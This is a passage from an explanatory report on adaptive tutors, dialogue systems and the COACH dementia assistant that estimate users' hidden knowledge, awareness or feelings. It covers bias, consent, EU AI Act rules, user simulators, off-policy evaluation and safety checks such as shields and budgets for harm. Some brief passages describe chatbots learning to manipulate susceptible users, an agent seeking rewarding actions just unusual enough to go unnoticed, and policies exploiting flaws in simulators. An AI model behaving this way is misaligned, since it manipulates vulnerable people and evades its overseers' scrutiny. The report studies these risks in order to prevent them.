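| Knowledge | Whether a student had learned a skill | Right and wrong answers | Later tests, which showed that the model overestimated weaker students |
| Awareness | Whether a COACH user knew what they were doing | Hand movements and pauses | One person's ratings of the videos |
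| Responsiveness | Whether a COACH user would follow a prompt | What the user did after each prompt | Weak, because the researchers couldn't always tell a response from an action already under way |
| Dementia level | How impaired a COACH user was | Behaviour over many sessions | A clinical test, which it matched only loosely |
| Affect | How a student felt while using a tutor | Statements the student clicked | None; a survey asked only whether the tutor seemed to understand |

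A caller can object when a dialogue system names the wrong restaurant, but a person with dementia cannot correct an assistive system's estimate of their awareness because they never see it.

### How feelings become a hidden variable

*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) explains how BayesAct, the model behind some of COACH's successors, adds emotion to a POMDP. The model builds on a sociological theory that people who share a culture largely agree on how good, powerful and active each kind of person or behaviour is. In surveys, people rate each quality on a scale from about −4.3 to 4.3. English speakers rate a professor at 1.7 for goodness, 1.8 for power and 0.5 for activity, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2.

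Events can change these impressions for a while. A professor who yells at a student seems less good and more active than professors in general. According to the theory, people dislike such gaps and act to reduce them. The size of the gap is called the deflection:

D = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)², summing over every rating i

Here f is the lasting rating, τ is the impression after the latest event, and the weight w is usually 1. Suppose a student has lasting ratings of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.8, then swears at the tutor, which changes the impression to −0.5, 0.8 and 1.3. The student's part of the deflection is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5.

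BayesAct's hidden state contains both sets of ratings for the system, the user and the latest behaviour, and anything else the application tracks, such as the student's skill. BayesAct infers this state from the user's words, which are converted into three ratings. Each action has a content and a manner, so a tutor can set the same exercise as a command or as a suggestion. The reward function takes the usual reward, for passing a test for example, and subtracts a penalty for deflection.

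In simulations, two BayesAct programs usually inferred each other's identity within about 15 steps, but they failed when noise was extreme. The simulated partners behaved as the theory predicts, so these runs can't show how well the method works with real people.

The only test with people was a pilot of a tutor for a graduate entrance exam. Twenty participants, mostly engineering students, answered questions and communicated with the tutor by clicking buttons with ready-made remarks. Ten used BayesAct, and ten used the same tutor with its emotional replies chosen at random. The BayesAct group gave significantly higher ratings for how well the tutor seemed to understand their mood, and found its replies less awkward. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the session.

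This comparison was easy to win because the random tutor's possible replies included "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this". A tutor that was always polite would have been a harder test. Hoey and colleagues also didn't measure whether students learned more or whether the estimates of their feelings were accurate.

### Wrong beliefs that persist

A system's mistaken belief about a person can persist, even though Bayes' rule should correct it as evidence comes in. The system chooses its actions based on that belief, and some actions produce very little evidence.

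Suppose a prompting system starts with a 90% belief that someone can't wash their hands alone, although they can. If it waits ten seconds before each prompt, a capable person starts the step unaided 80% of the time and an impaired person 20% of the time. Two unaided steps then raise the probability that the person is capable from 10% to 64%. But if the system prompts immediately, capable people complete the step 85% of the time and impaired people 80% of the time. After ten completed steps in a row, the probability is only 17%, and the system keeps prompting.

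The tutor that stopped giving quizzes because it overestimated its students had the same problem. In principle, a POMDP can avoid it by planning far enough ahead to account for the information gained by waiting. In its experiments, BayesAct planned only one step ahead, so it placed no value on gathering more information.

A model that assumes people don't change can also be slow to correct its mistakes. BayesAct represents its belief about the user as a few hundred guesses, and Hoey and colleagues found that these could collapse onto whichever guess started nearest the truth and get stuck there. They solved this by adding random noise to the guesses, which shifts each rating by up to about 0.15 per step when there are 300 guesses. They switched the noise off for the tutor, which began by assuming that every user was a typical student, so it would have been slow to adjust to someone who wasn't.

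The person may also come to fit the system's belief about them. For example, someone who gets a prompt before every step has little reason to remember what comes next. Mihailidis and colleagues argued that a system should help only when needed, to avoid confusing people and to keep them as mentally involved in the task as possible.

### Models that fit some students better than others

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, tested what happens when knowledge tracing uses the same probabilities for students who learn at different speeds. They simulated slow learners with a 5% chance of learning a skill from each question and fast learners with a 30% chance, keeping everything else the same. When they fitted one model to a mixture of both groups, it gave a learning rate of 9.6%.

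With the fitted probabilities, four correct answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.97, and the tutor moves on. For a slow learner, the estimate should be 0.84. The fitted learning rate is about twice the student's actual rate, so the tutor counts some lucky guesses as learning.

| How the tutor decides to move on | Slow learners who hadn't learned the skill | Fast learners who hadn't learned the skill | Unnecessary questions (slow, fast) |
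|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| The correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

A stricter rule nearly eliminates the gap but roughly doubles the number of unnecessary questions. Using the correct model for each group also helps, provided the tutor can identify which group a student belongs to.

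Separate models don't help if the theory of learning is wrong. Knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve gradually, using this formula for the chance of a correct answer after i questions:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γi)))

A student with a starting ability (θ) of −2 has a 27% chance of a correct answer after 20 questions if their learning rate (γ) is 0.05, and a 50% chance if it is 0.1. When the tutor declared that these students had mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. After the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, the figures were 45% and 56%, so the gap was still 11 percentage points.

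These students were simulated, and "slow" is only a rough stand-in for disadvantage. But the problem also occurs with real students. Corbett and Anderson noticed it when they introduced knowledge tracing, so they adjusted the probabilities for each student. In later experiments, weaker students still did worse on the final test, although the model predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material. Khan Academy, an online learning service, found that students who took longer to get ten correct answers in a row were more likely to get the next one wrong.

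Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted in *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* that most research on predicting language learners' progress focuses much more on accuracy than on fairness. Any observation model can have the same problem, as COACH's hand tracker did when it failed on darker skin.

### Using an estimate for something else

An estimate that is accurate enough for choosing a prompt may be far too inaccurate for another decision. Suppose a home assistant flags 90% of people with serious memory problems and 10% of everyone else, and 5% of its users have such problems. Only about a third of the people it flags will have them. If being flagged only leads to an extra reminder, the other two thirds will be slightly annoyed. If an insurer or a licensing office gets the same list, those people could lose their insurance or their right to drive. COACH's estimate of dementia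 level would be especially unsuitable for such decisions, because it placed people who washed almost unaided in its most impaired category.

The raw recordings create a similar risk. COST Action GoodBrother's *Audio- and Video-based AAL Applications* (2022), a white paper on technology for assisted living, notes that people often find cameras and microphones the most intrusive sensors because they capture so much in intimate places. The same equipment can support fall detection, activity monitoring and emotion recognition, so a family that accepts a camera for one of these purposes may later get the others through a software update.

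An estimate of someone's feelings can also help a system manipulate them, although the chatbots that learned to target susceptible users had no explicit model of emotion. Hoey and colleagues pointed out that a program with a model of what behaviour people consider normal could search for slightly unusual actions that earn it more reward but are close enough to normal to go unnoticed. They listed manipulative agents among the uses they planned to investigate.

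### What is lost without an estimate

A system with no estimate of its user has to treat everyone alike. A tutor that set everyone the same number of questions would have had to give about 46 unnecessary ones per student to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as knowledge tracing did. Knowledge tracing gave about five. The unfairness that Doroudi and Brunskill found is therefore a reason to improve the estimate, since tutoring without an estimate would be worse for slow learners or waste a lot of everyone's time.

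Simulations of a handwashing assistant based on BayesAct support the same conclusion. Prompts in one fixed tone worked as well as BayesAct for a simulated user with the identity of a "patient", but significantly worse for an "elder" or a "boss". The evidence is weak because the researchers built the simulation on the assumption that a badly judged tone confuses people. But it's plausible that a retired manager would resent being addressed as a patient.

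Asking people directly would avoid some of the guesswork, and callers and students can usually answer. COACH's designers didn't expect people with dementia to give explicit feedback. For them, the practical alternatives to an estimate are timed reminders or having another person stand at the sink with them, and both can be more intrusive.

### Who consents

The COACH participants' substitute decision-makers consented in writing after reading an information sheet and talking to the researchers. In the sessions with COACH, a researcher ran the system from out of sight while the caregiver watched discreetly from the hallway.

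A person may object to taking part in research even after a relative has signed the consent form. Canada's current research ethics policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, requires researchers to ask such people what they want if they have some ability to understand the research, and a refusal rules out their participation. People can also show that they want to stop by turning away or pushing a device aside. COACH couldn't represent a wish to stop, so an ignored prompt only lowered its estimate of the person's responsiveness.

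Agreeing to be helped also doesn't mean agreeing to have one's mental state estimated. A person might welcome camera-based reminders at the sink but refuse to let the same camera track their mental decline. Students often have even less choice, since they can't easily opt out of software the whole class uses.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of these estimates since 2 February 2025. Whether a ban applies depends on the details of each case, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

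One ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended the harm. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that learned to talk people with dementia into spending their savings, but it might not cover one that flatters gullible people, because gullibility isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

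The EU AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and that systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. The law firm Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as examples of emotions under the European Commission's guidelines. COACH's "awareness" doesn't resemble any of these.

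The Act also classes some systems as high-risk and attaches duties to them, such as managing risks and allowing human oversight. These include systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the result is only used to guide their next lesson. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they now apply to education from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

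| System | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-tracing tutor used by a school | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| School tutor that reads emotions from faces or voices | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| BayesAct tutor that uses clicked remarks | Probably outside the emotion ban, since the Commission's non-binding guidelines limit it to biometric data, but high-risk if a school uses it to assess students |
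| COACH, if sold as a medical device | Possibly high-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Telephone restaurant guide | Neither banned nor high-risk |

Many existing tutors may be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This could help them check whether a tutor works equally well for different ethnic groups or for disabled students, but it would require collecting more sensitive data.

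California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, regulates how a system behaves more than what it infers. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and it requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law could apply to a therapy-style chatbot, but it excludes bots used only for customer service, such as a booking line.

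The draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, went further. To protect users, it would have required providers to assess their emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. It applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, which would include companion chatbots and perhaps a BayesAct tutor.

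## How can these systems be tested and restricted before people rely on them?

Some of a policy's mistakes appear only when someone uses it, and that person may be a student or have dementia. Developers therefore look for mistakes beforehand with simulated users or records of earlier sessions. They can also restrict what the policy may do, in case they have missed some.

### Simulated callers

Dialogue researchers usually test a policy on a user simulator first. A common type, the agenda-based simulator, begins each call with a random goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant and getting its phone number. It turns the goal into an agenda, a stack of things the caller still has to say, and takes one or more items from the top on each turn. If the system asks "Did you want Indian food?", the simulator puts "no, Italian" on top of the stack and says that before moving on to the price.

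The agenda keeps the simulated caller's utterances consistent with its goal. Early simulators chose each utterance from statistics about the previous few, and Young and colleagues explained that keeping to a goal with this method would take more context than the available data could support. A separate error model then adds the kinds of errors a speech recogniser would make to the caller's words. To test a POMDP system, the error model must produce a full N-best list with realistic scores.

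Young and colleagues warned that POMDP optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulator. A policy can score highly on the simulator that trained it and then do badly with real callers. In an invented example, a successful call earns 20 points and each turn loses one. The system can suggest a restaurant immediately, which is right half the time, or ask a question first and always get it right. Simulated callers correct every wrong suggestion, which takes one more turn. Only 60% of real callers correct a wrong suggestion, and the rest accept the wrong restaurant.

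| Policy | Score with simulated callers | Score with real callers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest at once | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| Ask first | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Training on this simulator produces the worse policy. Testing on the same simulator then confirms the choice.

Young and colleagues recommended training and testing on different simulators. If the second simulated caller sometimes accepts a wrong restaurant, suggesting a restaurant early loses its advantage. But the test can't reveal errors that both simulators share, and simulators from the same research group may well share several.

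### Testing a tutor on several model students

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, extended this idea to tutors. Their method takes several plausible models of how students learn, fits each to existing data, and simulates every candidate policy on every model. The table shows how the results might look, with invented test scores out of 16:

| Simulated student | Policy planned with knowledge tracing | Policy planned with forgetting | Fixed order |
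|---|---|---|---|
| Learns and never forgets | 12.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Improves gradually | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Learns and forgets | 8.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The policy planned with forgetting is the safer choice because it beats the fixed order under all three models. A developer who looked only at the first row would instead choose the policy planned with knowledge tracing.

The researchers developed the method because simulations with a single model had favoured an adaptive teaching policy for a fractions tutor, but when they tested several policies with students, they found no significant difference in what the students learned. The simulations had also assumed that every student would do 40 problems. In the classroom, students on a simple baseline policy did about 48, while those on the other policies averaged 28 or fewer.

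The group later used the matrix to choose a new policy for the same tutor. This policy set the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the student had probably mastered. Most of the models predicted it would beat the baseline by at least one point out of 16, and the highest predicted gain was 2.23 points. In an experiment with 220 pupils, the new policy did not do significantly better.

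The researchers later identified two likely reasons. The pupils were quite different from those in the earlier data, and the new policy set problems in a very different order from any in the data used to fit the models. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence when they were all fitted to data from similar students doing similar work.

Developers can also check a simulated student against past experiments. In one study of fractions practice, students did better during practice when similar problems were grouped, but better on a later test when the problems were mixed. A computational model of learning predicted both effects without using the students' results. Relying on a simulator that predicted only the practice scores would have meant grouping similar problems, which led to worse results on the later test.

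### Language models as simulated users

Language models have made simulators much easier to build, since a developer can ask one to play a confused customer or a struggling student. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed that many studies train or test language-model tutors with students simulated this way, but that little work had measured how realistic those students are. They proposed measuring the students' language, behaviour and thinking separately, because a simulated pupil can sound like a child and still make mistakes that no child would make.

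*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports consistent differences between people and language models playing users with a task to complete. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 user simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between the range of behaviour they produced and that of real users. The simulators reproduced some common patterns, missed others and added some that real users didn't show. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

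Safety tests can miss problems when simulated users lack patterns of behaviour found in real users. If 2% of real users reward flattery and no simulated user does, even a million simulated conversations will not show how a chatbot behaves with those people.

Researchers still have little human data to compare simulators with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists earlier studies, including one of web search with 31 people and one of retail customer service with about 360. Neither of these two modelled user satisfaction, so they can't show whether a simulator gives the realistic ratings that a system trained on user-facing reward needs.

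### Using records of earlier sessions

Off-policy evaluation avoids simulators by estimating a new policy's results from sessions run under an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to sessions in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done:

V = (1/m) · Σ wᵢ Rᵢ, summing over the m recorded sessions

Here Rᵢ is the total reward in session i. To get the weight wᵢ, the method divides the new policy's probability of each action in the session by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios together.

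Suppose a tutor tossed a coin to decide whether each of 1,000 students got a worked example or a quiz. Students given the example scored 8 on average, and those given the quiz scored 6. To evaluate a policy that always gives the example, each example session gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each quiz session gets 0, so the estimate is 8. For a policy that gives the example 80% of the time, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is 7.6.

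The calculation needs no model of the student, and the estimate is correct on average, but it becomes useless in long sessions. If the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, only one session in about a million (2²⁰) will match a given deterministic policy throughout. With 10,000 recorded sessions, there is a 99% chance that none will match, which gives an estimate of zero. If one does match, its weight of about a million makes the estimate roughly 100 times too high.

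A better version weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. After three steps, one session in eight still matches the new policy's choices, so this gives useful estimates of early rewards. It doesn't improve the estimate of a final test score, which comes after all 20 steps. The old policy must also have tried the actions being evaluated. For example, records from a tutor that never gave quizzes can't be used to estimate the effect of quizzes.

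### A teaching policy chosen from logs

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues used importance sampling on a problem with few enough decisions to suit it. In their game, Refraction, children learn fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. The system chose the order of the concepts, making only six choices per player. The reward was the number of concepts a player completed, not counting the first.

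For about six weeks, the game chose at random from the permitted options for 11,300 players. The researchers used records of this play to compare many kinds of policy. Because the mix of players changed over time, for instance during school holidays, they tested each policy on data from a different period than its training data.

The comparison showed that the model that predicts players best doesn't necessarily produce the best policy. As the researchers increased the number of hidden states from 5 to 20, predictions of new data kept improving, but the estimated reward peaked at 10 states. The larger models were better at predicting details that were irrelevant to choosing which concept to teach next.

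They then tried four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy, a POMDP with 10 hidden states, earned 32% more reward than either a random order or the order the game's designers had chosen. The designers' order did slightly worse than random, and the best fixed order was not significantly better than random. All four results fell within the ranges that importance sampling had predicted.

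This is good evidence that logs can identify a better policy before anyone uses it. But those ranges were wide, and the paper doesn't report whether the adaptive policy was significantly better than the best fixed order. The reward measured how far children got before they quit. Mandel and colleagues argued that finishing a concept requires some mastery, but they could not give a final test to players who were free to leave. The trial therefore doesn't show how much more the children learned.

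### Forbidden actions and budgets for harm

The simplest restriction is to remove some actions. The game Refraction never repeated a concept or gave an advanced level before the tutorial it depended on. These rules allowed 560 of the 5,040 possible sequences of six different concepts chosen from seven. Such rules hold even when the system's belief about the player is wrong. They can't stop harm that builds up from individually acceptable actions, such as repeating a prompt that is helpful once but distressing the tenth time.

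A constrained POMDP can limit that kind of harm. It gives each harm its own measure, cᵢ, and its own budget, Bᵢ, and looks for the policy that will:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ Bᵢ for every harm i

E is the expected value, and each sum runs over the steps of a session. A penalty, by contrast, lets reward offset harm at a set rate, so a policy can cause any amount of harm if the reward is large enough. The figures below are for an invented handwashing assistant that earns 300 points when the user finishes and loses 4 for each needless prompt.

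| Policy | Sessions finished | Needless prompts per session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely prompt | 70% | 0.2 | 209.2 |
| Prompt after a pause | 80% | 1.0 | 236.0 |
| Prompt at once | 85% | 4.0 | 239.0 |

The penalty selects the policy that prompts at once. If discounting is ignored, a budget of one needless prompt per session selects the policy that waits for a pause. Raising the penalty to 6 would also select the waiting policy, but only for these users. If prompting at once helped the next group finish 90% of sessions, the higher penalty would select that policy, and the group would get four needless prompts per session, while the budget would still allow only one.

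With separate budgets, a system also can't make up for calling the caregiver too often by prompting less. But a budget limits only the average, so a limit of one needless prompt per session could mean one for everybody, or ten for one person in ten and none for the rest. The best policy may also involve chance. With a budget of two, for example, the assistant would do best to prompt at once in a randomly chosen third of sessions and wait for a pause in the others.

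The system also has to detect the harm. After COACH's belief drifted, it probably estimated that many of its soap prompts to people who had finished were needed, so those prompts would have used little of a budget for needless ones. A limit on all soap prompts would have counted every one, regardless of COACH's estimate.

### Shields and handing over to a person

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that break a safety rule. In a POMDP, the shield may have to base this check on the belief. For the voicemail system, a shield could block deletion unless the probability of "delete" is above 0.95. Two "delete" answers raise the probability to only 0.868, so the shield would make the system ask again. A third raises it to 0.958, and the shield would allow the deletion.

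A shield of this kind can fail when the belief it checks is inaccurate. For the caller whose accent makes the recogniser mistakenly return "delete" 40% of the time, the true probability that they want to delete the message is 0.74 after three such results, but the shield would still allow the deletion. Keeping deleted messages for 30 days would protect this caller better, because it doesn't depend on estimating what they want.

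Handing over to a person also works best when the trigger is something the system can observe directly, since a trigger based on the system's own uncertainty fails when the system is confident but wrong. A simple rule might call the caregiver after three ignored prompts in a row. In the COACH trial, participants ignored 253 of 299 prompts. If they ignored each one independently, about 60% of runs of three prompts would trigger a call. Many of those calls would be unnecessary, since half the prompts were mistakes. The rule also assumes a caregiver is free to come, which may not be true on a busy ward.

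### Proving what a policy will do

Simulation tests a sample of possible sessions. If a dangerous sequence occurs once in 100,000 sessions, 10,000 simulated sessions will probably miss it. A model checker instead calculates the probability from all the sequences the model allows.

Researchers applied this to COACH's task by describing handwashing as a set of MDPs in PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models. They identified which factors mattered most and derived general rules for choosing a policy for each type of user. Because the models were MDPs, this analysis leaves out the mistaken beliefs behind many of COACH's false alarms.

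The answer also depends on the probabilities in the model, even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a system prompts up to five times and then calls the caregiver. If each prompt works 95% of the time, as in SNAP's example tables, the system will call the caregiver about once in three million attempts. If each works 20% of the time, as in the COACH trial, it will call the caregiver in about a third of attempts.

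Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching*, developed a way to check a POMDP tutor without following every possible sequence. The aim is to prove that after t* lessons the tutor's belief that the student has learned the target will be at least λ. The proof needs a function B(t, b) of the time and the belief, called a barrier certificate, that meets three conditions:

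- B is below zero for the belief at the start.
- B is above zero for every belief at time t* that falls short of λ.
- B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the tutor shows and however the student answers.

If B starts below zero and never increases, it can't be above zero at time t*, so the belief can't fall short.

In a simple example, a student watches a series of videos, and u is the chance that the student hasn't learned the skill. It starts at 0.6, and each video multiplies it by 0.7. The function B = u / 0.7ᵗ − 0.605, where t is the number of videos watched, starts at −0.005 and stays there. If u were still above 0.05 after seven videos, B would have to be above 0.002, which is impossible. So the chance that the student knows the skill is at least 95% by then. Calculating u directly would be just as easy here, but a certificate can also cover a course with many possible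 lessons and answers.

Ahmadi and colleagues tried the method on two teaching algorithms in a toy problem with 16 possible hypotheses. They could certify that the better one, which guided the learner through intermediate steps, would reach a belief of 0.8 after nine examples. They could certify only 0.55 after 15 examples for the other, which picked the example that narrowed the possibilities most in the worst case. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that a tutor will fail, because the search covered only simple functions, but the second algorithm also performed poorly in simulations.

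No people took part, and the certificate concerns the tutor's belief about the student. A tutor with a mistaken model of its student could therefore have a valid certificate even if the student learned nothing.

### What to measure after release

Once people are using a system, developers can check it against a measure it wasn't trained to improve. A tutor trained on practice answers needs to be checked with a later test that students take without it, and a booking line trained on ratings needs to be checked by counting the callers who got what they wanted. Developers have to keep the measure out of training, and it has to cover the harm in question. A mathematics test, for example, won't show whether students have become reluctant to try a problem alone.

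An average over all users can hide a group that the system serves badly. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for choosing a policy from logs often overlook differences between students or patients. In *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, Azhar, Segal and Gal tested how well their question-ordering policies worked for stronger and weaker learners. Small groups are harder to check because they have so few members in a trial. With 500 people per version, a group that makes up 2% of users will have about ten members in each version. Developers can also only compare the groups they think of, and a chatbot may learn to target people by a trait that nobody recorded.

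Dependence on a system can be seen only when the system is removed. The COACH researchers alternated periods with and without the system, and the same design can show whether people do worse on their own after using it than they did before. Suppose someone completed an average of 4.0 of the five handwashing steps alone before getting an assistant, and 3.4 when it was later withdrawn. If similar people who never had the assistant declined from 4.0 to 3.7 over the same months, dementia probably explains half of the fall, and dependence may explain the rest. Withdrawal can be unsafe for someone who needs the system, so a caregiver has to be present, and the caregiver's help makes the result harder to interpret.

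A check for belief drift compares what the system believes with independent evidence. A tutor could give an extra question to a random sample of students whose estimated chance of knowing a skill is 95%. With the 10% slip rate and 20% guess rate from the fractions example, about 87% should answer correctly. If only 70% do, the share who know the skill is closer to 71%. The sample has to be random because a tutor that overestimates its students won't quiz them otherwise. A low score doesn't show whether students have forgotten the skill, never learned it, or make more careless mistakes than the model assumes. For someone with dementia there may be no equivalent question, so an observer has to watch a sample of sessions and judge what the user knew at each moment.
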